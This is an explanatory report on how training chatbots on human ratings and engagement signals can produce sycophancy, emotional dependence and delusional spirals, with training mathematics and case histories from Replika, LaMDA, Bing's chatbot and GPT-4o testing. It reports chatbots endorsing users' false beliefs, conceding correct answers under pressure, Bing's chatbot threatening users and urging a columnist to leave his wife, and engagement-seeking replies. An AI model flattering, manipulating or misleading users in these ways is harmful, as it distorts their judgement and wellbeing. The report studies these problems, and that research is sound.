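# Training chatbots on human feedback, early exposure to experimental systems, and psychological harm to users

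## How chatbots learn from human ratings, and what psychological harm means

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the companion app Replika, run on a large language model, a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. The model's knowledge comes mainly from text that people have written. Its manner comes largely from a later stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate its replies and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the ones they rated highly more likely.

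People often rate agreement, warmth and flattery highly, so a system trained on their ratings may come to agree, reassure and flatter more than is good for the user. Some users have grown deeply attached to chatbots, and a smaller number have become convinced of false things over weeks of conversation. The subject became widely known after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because of its flattery. Whether such harm occurs is a separate question from whether the training causes it.

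### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has a network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text and corrects it each time. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

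The next stage is fine-tuning on example replies. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of questions with good answers. The classic example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with largely the same method as the first ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with answers from hired labelers, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. This stage teaches a model to imitate particular answers, but not to tell which of two passable answers is better.

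Comparisons supply that information, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The pairs, drawn from about 33,000 prompts, are preference data, meaning records of which of two replies a person judged better. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They usually hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with other aims, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

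A second network, the reward model, then turns the comparisons into scores. The usual recipe rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies to it. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first reply to the second. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first reply scores one point higher, and 88% if it scores two points higher. It depends only on the difference between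 the scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change it.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over all the recorded pairs, where $y_c$ is the reply the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. This quantity is large when the rejected reply has the higher score. The formula does not include the rater's reasons. If raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies slightly more often than not, flattery raises a reply's score, in addition to any points it gets for being right. The scores are also rough. In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted the fifth group's choices about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

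The last stage is reinforcement learning proper. The chatbot receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the network towards replies with higher scores. The aim is to find the model that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

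The symbol $\pi$ stands for the chatbot, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\max_\pi$ means "choose the chatbot that makes what follows as large as possible". $D$ is the collection of training prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average", first over prompts from $D$ and then over the chatbot's own replies. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, kept fixed as it was after fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's reply probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised, so a large $\beta$ keeps the chatbot close to the starting model. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a chatbot trained too hard to raise its score starts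 giving bad replies that the reward model rates highly.

The objective has a known ideal solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their starting point. In the notation used here it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a reply, $\pi^*$, is proportional ($\propto$) to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting model gives only two replies to a prompt, a flattering one 20% of the time and a frank one 80%, and the flattering one's reward is one point higher. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its share rises from 20% to about 65%. A preference that 73% of raters share can thus change the model's behaviour much more than any rater chose. A reply that the starting model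 never gives stays at zero probability, because the procedure only reweights replies the model already gives. Real training only approximates this solution.

The objective also has a short horizon. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode. The prompt may contain a long conversation, but the score covers only the next reply. The formula does not include what the user believes or how the user feels a month later.

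Training has become more complex since 2022. Leading models now go through many rounds, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and other AI models do some of the judging. Developers still use human preferences, and according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The reward now combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the reply, and adds that the weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

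### Comparisons, thumbs and return visits

"Human feedback" in this setting can mean three quite different things, and public argument often runs them together.

Paid raters compare replies by following written instructions, so what the model learns depends a good deal on those instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. A company can therefore pursue engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, without using any usage figures in the reward.

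User feedback, such as a thumbs up or a heart, comes from the people the reply was written for. Nobody tells them what to look for, and they usually judge one reply alone. They also rarely leave feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. A model trained on hearts therefore learns from a small share of messages and from the users inclined to mark them.

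Usage figures, such as session length and retention, record behaviour but include no judgement of the chatbot. Han and colleagues count a user as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first day of use. People may come back because the chatbot helped, out of habit, or because they have nobody else to talk to, and all of them are counted the same way.

Usage figures are also hard to train on. A return visit comes days after the replies that may have prompted it, and an engagement statistic doesn't directly show the training algorithm which words to change. Meta's developers therefore used stand-ins, mainly a reward model trained on annotators' rankings, along with smaller models that predicted signals such as whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They then ran seven-day A/B tests, giving some users a new version and others the old one, to see whether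 engagement had risen.

The choice of stand-in matters. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), training directly on predicted retention achieved less than half the gain of training on a blend of conversational signals, while rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the blend's gain. These results are weak evidence of how real people would behave, because they come from simulated dialogues and a predicted rate of return. But they suggest that a developer who wants return visits could end up with an agreeable chatbot without intending to.

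### Words for the behaviour and words for the harm

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, such as assuring someone that a ruinous investment is brilliant. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition that is easier to measure: how strongly replies endorse a false belief conveyed in the user's message. They exclude mistakes that a model makes regardless of what the user seems to think, because those show ignorance. Other researchers also count unearned praise and uncritical moral support. Warmth alone, such as comforting a mourner, does not count.

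Engagement-seeking behaviour means replies that tend to prolong or restart contact whether or not this serves the user, such as reproaching a user who says good night. It can occur even when the chatbot does not agree with the user. Relationship-seeking behaviour, which overlaps with it, means replies that present the system as a friend or partner by simulating emotion or telling stories about itself. All these terms describe patterns in text and do not imply that the machine intends anything.

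The psychological harms here are changes in people, and they include emotional dependence, delusions and psychosis. Emotional dependence means needing contact with the chatbot to feel well and becoming distressed when it is unavailable. Long hours of use alone do not show dependence, because a programmer may use a chatbot all day and not miss it at weekends. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear contrary evidence and that their culture or community does not share. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disorganised thinking. A person can have a delusion without the other symptoms.

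"AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use. Some psychiatrists object to the label because most reported cases involve delusions without other psychotic symptoms. A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which a user's false belief grows stronger while the chatbot supports it, whether or not the user is ill.

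Judgement and wellbeing need to be measured separately because they can move in opposite directions. A man who is told he was entirely right in a quarrel with his sister may feel better but judge the quarrel less accurately, and satisfaction ratings would miss that harm. A woman who talks to a companion app every evening may still see her situation quite accurately but grow lonelier, which a test of reasoning would not detect.

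### What a causal case needs

The claim that training on human approval harms users psychologically breaks down into four:

1. The signal favours the behaviour. Raters, users or usage figures reward agreement or attachment over replies that would serve the user better.
2. Training strengthens the behaviour, so that the chatbot shows more of it afterwards than before.
3. Users meet enough of it in ordinary use for an effect to be plausible.
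4. Meeting it changes their judgement or their wellbeing.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Raters may favour flattery, but a larger reward for accuracy may cancel out the effect. A chatbot may give way when researchers ask trick questions but seldom do so in ordinary conversation. Even if it does so in only 1% of replies, though, someone who receives 200 replies a day will encounter the behaviour about twice a day. Users may also recognise that a chatbot gives praise too freely and discount it. If the fourth claim is true but either of the first two is false, chatbots do harm people, but the ratings are not the cause. The cause might instead be the romances and conspiracy stories in the pretraining text, or a developer's instruction to play an affectionate character. Preference data bear on the first claim, comparisons of a model before and after training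 on the second, and records of real conversations on the third.

The fourth needs experiments on people. A survey might find that the heaviest users of chatbots are also the most distressed. Heavy use may have caused the distress, distress may have driven people to the chatbot, or a bereavement may have caused both, and the survey results would look the same in all three cases. Researchers can adjust only for the other causes they have measured. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or to none. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be chance is evidence that the chatbot caused it.

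Han and colleagues report both correlational and experimental evidence. Among Meta AI users, a first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, because people who already liked the product may have both given more hearts and returned more often. The researchers also randomly assigned users to differently trained versions and counted hearts. That experiment shows how the training affected hearts, but not whether hearts lead to return visits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations ran on average more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The cause is unclear here too, since romance may keep people in the conversation, or people already settling in for a long one may be more likely to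 turn romantic.

Companies already run randomised trials, but they usually measure approval or use. Nie and colleagues measured engagement over a week, and the A/B measures OpenAI named in May 2025 were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of these records a user's judgement or mood.

Trials also have limits. If researchers randomly assign the chatbot version but participants choose how long to talk to it, any link between time spent and loneliness is still only a correlation. A month-long trial with a thousand participants would probably miss a harm that affects one user in ten thousand, and no ethics board would let researchers assign people prone to psychosis to a chatbot likely to reinforce their delusions. Evidence of the rarest and most serious harms has to come from case reports, transcripts and clinical records, which can show that something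 happened more reliably than why it happened.

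## The first people exposed: companion users, testers and early adopters, 2020 to 2024

People became attached to conversational programs long before anyone trained one on human ratings. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum wrote its rules by hand, and it did not learn from its users' reactions. Some people still confided in it. His secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. He seems to have meant the impression that the program understood them, not an illness. The question for later systems is how much training on human ratings added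 to this attachment.

### Replika and the dispute inside OpenAI

In 2020 OpenAI began selling other developers access to its language model GPT-3. One customer was the maker of the companion app Replika. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe what followed in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told the reporters that many users fell in love with their companions. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely.

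They worried about how users reacted when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. That comes close to emotional dependence, since the distress followed a loss of access. Nobody counted how many users felt this way, though, and contented users had less reason to post. But when researchers surveyed Replika users in late 2021, about 3% volunteered that the app had kept them from attempting suicide. The forum posts and survey answers are both self-reports with no comparison group.

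Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued in memos and chat messages. Krueger and some others thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in 2025, when families were already suing OpenAI, but the company had changed its policy four years earlier.

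Ratings probably had little to do with OpenAI's part in this. The GPT-3 that it first offered was a base model, which had only been pretrained. OpenAI was also testing versions tuned with human feedback to follow instructions, but it didn't make them the default until January 2022, and it had built them to carry out single requests, not to keep a conversation going. It is unclear whether Replika ever used these versions. Replika's developers may have selected or tuned replies using their users' ratings, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether they did. The case therefore can't show that training on approval caused the attachment. Another possible explanation is that Replika was sold as a friend. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as human, points out that the label "AI companion" already frames a system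 as a social partner.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google trained its conversational model LaMDA on people's ratings, but without reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and others judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Five people judged each reply, and three had to agree. A reply counted as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Crowdworkers also rated replies for safety in a further 8,000 conversations.

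The developers then trained LaMDA to predict these judgements for its own draft replies. In use, the model wrote several drafts, a filter dropped those with a low predicted safety score, and the user saw the draft with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. Suppose a dull draft has probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1, and a striking one 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The dull draft scores 3.45 and the striking one 4.3, so the user sees the striking one even though it is slightly less likely to make sense. The developers also used the predicted scores to pick 800,000 conversational turns out of 2.5 million, and fine-tuned the model on those.

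None of these labels rewards agreement or warmth, and Thoppilan and colleagues write that they pursued interestingness separately from the model's ability to keep users talking. But a rater could well find a chatbot's account of its own loneliness interesting. A later training stage taught the model to check factual claims against outside sources, except claims made on behalf of an improvised persona, such as having baked three cakes last week. This fact-checking would not have corrected the model if it claimed to have feelings.

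Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been trying out the laboratory's systems since 2016. He told Futurism in 2023 that for one quarter of 2021 his job included testing LaMDA for bias. He held many conversations with the model and reported problems to the developers so that they could retrain it. Some of his questions concerned religion, and Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, followed them up out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in an interview that appeared in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* in June 2022. Other replies described loneliness and a fear of being turned off.

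Lemoine concluded that the system was sentient and published a transcript. Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with the chatbot, and that nobody else had claimed it appeared to be alive. The company placed him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him. In his last blog post about LaMDA before the interview, he wrote to the model that he missed it and hoped to talk to it again soon.

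These accounts describe an attachment and a firm belief but give no evidence of illness. They also don't establish what role the ratings played. Lemoine told Futurism that the version he came to think of as awake was more elaborate, handling images and sound and drawing on many other Google services, so the published training method may not describe it fully. He also said that the developers had trained LaMDA to help people with their needs, and that this led it to psychoanalyse them, which he considered dangerous for users under psychological stress. This is his own interpretation of the system's behaviour, but it is an early warning from a tester that training for helpfulness could put vulnerable people at risk.

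### Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT's voice

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, at first for a limited group. It ran on an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4 and often used the name Sydney, a code name from its development. Within days users were posting hostile and threatening replies they had received from it. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model. About ten days after the launch, it capped conversations at five turns and made the program end them when users asked about its feelings. Many users were furious, and some argued that Microsoft had mutilated a sentient being.

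It is not publicly clear how far either company had trained this version on human ratings. However, training on approval is unlikely to have produced the threats and insults, because raters seldom reward them. They look more like unstable behaviour, which more training on ratings might have reduced. The declarations of love are harder to explain, because a text predictor can learn romance from fiction and raters might also like it. Microsoft's fix does not show whether long conversations caused the behaviour, because the company changed the chatbot's instructions at about the same time as it shortened conversations.

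*The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient* (Bove, 2023) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objected that people had made a game of provoking the Bing chatbot. Lemoine, who had not tried Bing himself, partly agreed. He told Futurism that Roose's conversation was not standard operation, but that developers also need to know what a system reliably does in the 1% of cases where people push certain buttons. Bove also reports that such exchanges had left users anxious and unsettled, though nobody measured how anxious they were or for how long.

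The outside testers of ChatGPT's voice mode used a much friendlier system. Between March and June 2024, more than 100 of them, from 29 countries, tried successive versions of GPT-4o, a model that could talk aloud. They were red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour so that the developer can correct it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), mentions similar language among outside and internal testers, including "This is our last day together."

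In this case the developer says it trained the model on human preferences. But GPT-4o also answered speech in about a third of a second on average, much as a person would, and its voice sighed and paused for breath. The testers' remarks can't show whether the preference training, the voice or the novelty prompted them. Some may have been jokes or politeness. OpenAI called the instances apparently benign, didn't say how many there were, and said it needed to study how such effects develop over longer periods. The voice mode prompted the company's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, voice made no difference in that study.

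Researchers have still not filled the gap in evidence about human-like design. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites the testers' remarks as an example of how a human voice can encourage attachment. It also lists design features that may contribute to dependence, but the list is based on conceptual analysis, not experiments.

### Whether early exposure is a risk in itself

One hypothesis is that using a system early is risky however it was trained. Safeguards are unfinished. The first ten voice testers used versions still in development, and early safety measures were in place only for the next group of 30. Sessions can also run long because the developer has not yet learned that they need a limit, as happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Early users also have no shared knowledge of how the system behaves. In November 2022, when Microsoft was testing a version of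 the Bing chatbot in India, someone posted an apparent transcript on the company's support forum in which the chatbot called the user delusional and insisted that complaints were useless. By February 2023, thousands of people could have recognised this behaviour.

Secrecy makes this worse for testers inside a company. Lemoine could not discuss his experience with the public without breaking his employer's rules. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, social scientists at Microsoft Research, note that non-disclosure agreements may prevent employees who test models from raising concerns publicly. In early 2023, Lemoine called the technology "incredibly experimental" and its release dangerous.

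If the hypothesis is right, people should do worse with a system in its first weeks than similar people do with the same system a year later. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Early exposure also did not always mean long sessions, since the first ten voice testers could send only single messages, without follow-up. Most of the reported delusion cases date from 2025, when ChatGPT had been public for more than two years. That counts somewhat against novelty as the main cause, although by then the product had hundreds of millions of users, many of them new to it, and OpenAI kept changing the model.

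Self-selection could explain much of the pattern, even if new systems pose no special danger. People who seek out an untested companion app during a lockdown may already be lonelier than others, and someone with a lifelong interest in souls and talking machines is more likely than most to ask a chatbot about its soul. Google's remark about its hundreds of other staff supports this explanation, since we would expect more than one such case if exposure alone were enough. But Google was defending itself, and its remark covers only people who made a claim, not colleagues who privately half-believed the same thing or had grown fond of LaMDA. Few of those colleagues are likely to have questioned LaMDA for as long as Lemoine did. OpenAI's A/B tests could avoid the selection problem if the company also measured users' wellbeing.

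Another objection to counting this as harm is that belief in machine sentience, even if mistaken, is not an illness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Michigan Public that people are easily fooled, as when they see a face in the moon, and people who see that face are not unwell. A delusion, as the term is used here, has to persist despite clear contrary evidence, and there is no agreed test for sentience that could supply it. Lemoine also told Futurism that he might be projecting properties onto these systems that they don't have, and people don't usually talk about their delusions that way. The objection seems right about illness, but it does not show that the conversations left his judgement unaffected. A system that readily produces first-person accounts of loneliness gives users poor evidence about what it is, and someone may rely on that evidence without being ill. The AI researcher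 Margaret Mitchell predicted at the time that if one person perceived consciousness, more would follow.

Internet forums contain many claims about people who experiment heavily with language models. One writer who often posts about the models' behaviour describes a rise in messages from people frightened by their conversations with ChatGPT, and thinks that some of the most devoted experimenters have become unwell. Another person spent an evening asking Claude about its inner experience, noticed a crush beginning and decided to stop chatting with it casually. These are anecdotes, and they change in the retelling. One forum timeline said that an OpenAI researcher wrote in 2024 that constant sessions with Claude had made it hard to talk to most humans, until a reader pointed out that the quotation was about talking to other chatbots. Such posts can suggest what to study, but they can't show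 that heavy experimenters fare worse than anyone else.

### Red-teamers and disturbing content

Researchers have studied red-teamers, one group of early testers, in some detail, but for a different kind of harm. A red-teamer may spend hours writing as a white supremacist would, to test whether a model will produce similar text. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that employers should treat the resulting strain as a matter of workplace safety. Their argument rests largely on comparisons with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They also cite an experiment that bears on whether technical knowledge protects people. Participants who gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual learner showed bodily signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. Some stress remained even when she communicated only by text.

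The direct evidence is more limited. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content and interviewed 22, and reported intrusive thoughts, poorer sleep, constant alertness and moral injury, meaning distress at having acted against one's own values. Some testers felt worse about themselves the better they did the job. Yet the average respondent rated their sleep between fair and good and seldom had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Only nine respondents were red-teamers, and they typically spent about 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the sample spent 30 to 40. Pendse and colleagues also note that testers in a study by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, felt positive about the work.

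In an experiment reported in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul spent 45 minutes coaxing chatbots into insulting people like themselves. Between the surveys before and after the task, average distress rose by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the participants' changes, conventionally a large effect, and negative mood rose almost as much. Self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions. There was no control group, so the stress of a demanding task may account for part of the rise, and the scores do not cover the following week. The researchers had also screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma, which probably made the reactions milder.

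Disturbing content and attachment call for different remedies. A filter that blocks cruel replies protects a red-teamer but doesn't help someone who has fallen in love with a polite chatbot. Training on approval could plausibly reduce the harm from disturbing content while increasing the harm from attachment. The two kinds of harm can still overlap. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a few participants briefly felt that personal achievement was out of their reach, and one accepted the insults without contesting them. The hostile content had apparently changed what they believed about themselves, at least temporarily.

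There appears to be no systematic study of attachment or changed beliefs among laboratory staff or early testers. Even on disturbing content, Gillespie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that far too little was known about red-teaming and its effects. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 red-teamers that included questions about their emotional reactions to harmful output. A proper study would record testers' mood, social contact and beliefs about the system before they gained access, compare them with colleagues who had no access, and follow both groups for some months after testing ended.

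## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy: findings from 2022 to 2026

The early cases do not show whether ratings made chatbots more agreeable, because none includes a comparison of the same model before and after training on ratings. Researchers at Anthropic began to make that comparison in 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models messages in which invented users described their background and opinions, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. The score was the share of answers that matched the user's stated view, so a model that ignored that view would score about 50%.

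Anthropic's large models already agreed with the user before any RLHF, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). Soon after the original finding, a forum post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reported that OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only about 53% to 57% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic had already tuned its starting model to imitate a polite assistant.

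### What raters and reward models favoured in 2023

A second Anthropic team, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), examined the ratings themselves in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), all old models whose results shouldn't be read as describing current ones. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, even though they could name the real author.

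To find out what raters reward, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose a reply. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points. Both matching the user's beliefs and being truthful raised a reply's chances, and matching beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest.

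The researchers also wrote or collected 266 misconceptions and used Claude 2's reward model to score replies to a user who stated one. A persuasive reply endorsing the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was uneven, because a person had written the short correction, while the endorsement was the best of 4,096 drafts as ranked by an earlier Claude's reward model. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, so they may sometimes have chosen the endorsement because they didn't know it was false, rather than because they preferred agreement.

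Using the reward model to improve replies had mixed effects. When the researchers drew up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, the replies went along with users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, but it already did both when that stage began.

### How training amplifies agreement

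Shapira and colleagues give a mathematical account of when training increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. They start from the ideal solution described earlier, in which training reweights each reply by $e^{kr}$. The optimisation strength, $k$, is $1/\beta$.

Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that endorse the belief, and assume that the rest correct it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{kr}$ over the endorsing replies and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. The share of endorsing replies after training, $p'$, is then

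$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

and subtracting the old share gives the change:

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The denominator is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, that is, when endorsing replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model endorses the belief half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the model endorses the belief almost always or almost never.

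Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, an endorsement earns a reward of 1.0, a correction earns 0.5, and the optimisation strength is 2. Then $m_1 = e^{2 \times 1.0} \approx 7.39$ and $m_0 = e^{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.72$, so

$$p' = \frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} = \frac{2.22}{2.22 + 1.90} \approx 0.54$$

Agreement with the false belief rises from 30% to about 54%. If both kinds of reply earn the same reward, $m_1$ equals $m_0$, the two cancel, and the share stays at 30% however strong the optimisation is. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

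| Agreement before training | Reward for endorsing | Reward for correcting | Strength $k$ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 54% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 30% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 14% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 | 60% |

With fixed rewards like these, stronger optimisation always increases the effect of the gap. The rewards for real replies vary, though, and the exponential gives most of the weight to the best replies. Suppose every endorsement earns 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10% are excellent and earn 3. Endorsements have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and at a strength of 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At a strength of 2, the excellent corrections outweigh the endorsements, and agreement falls to 7%. The average reward reliably predicts the direction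 of change only when optimisation is weak. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall under one reward model.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation can enlarge a gap in rewards but can't create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the ratings. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that a rater picks one reply over the other. Only comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting reply can set the two groups apart. The researchers therefore measure rater bias as the average log-odds over such pairs:

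$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an endorsing reply from the starting model, $y_0$ is a correcting one, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the endorsement. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters perfectly and the developer has unlimited comparisons, $B$ equals the gap between the average rewards for endorsing and correcting replies. When the formula fits badly, $B$ guarantees a gap in the same direction only if it exceeds a margin that depends on the misfit.

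The gap of 0.5 in the worked example means that raters choose the endorsement 62% of the time. If they chose it 56% of the time, which is about the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' data, the gap would be 0.24. At a strength of 2, that gap would raise agreement from 30% to 41%. In practice, raters' preference for accuracy would offset some of this increase when the belief being endorsed is false.

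A bare majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten endorsing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09 because very low win rates count heavily on the log-odds scale.

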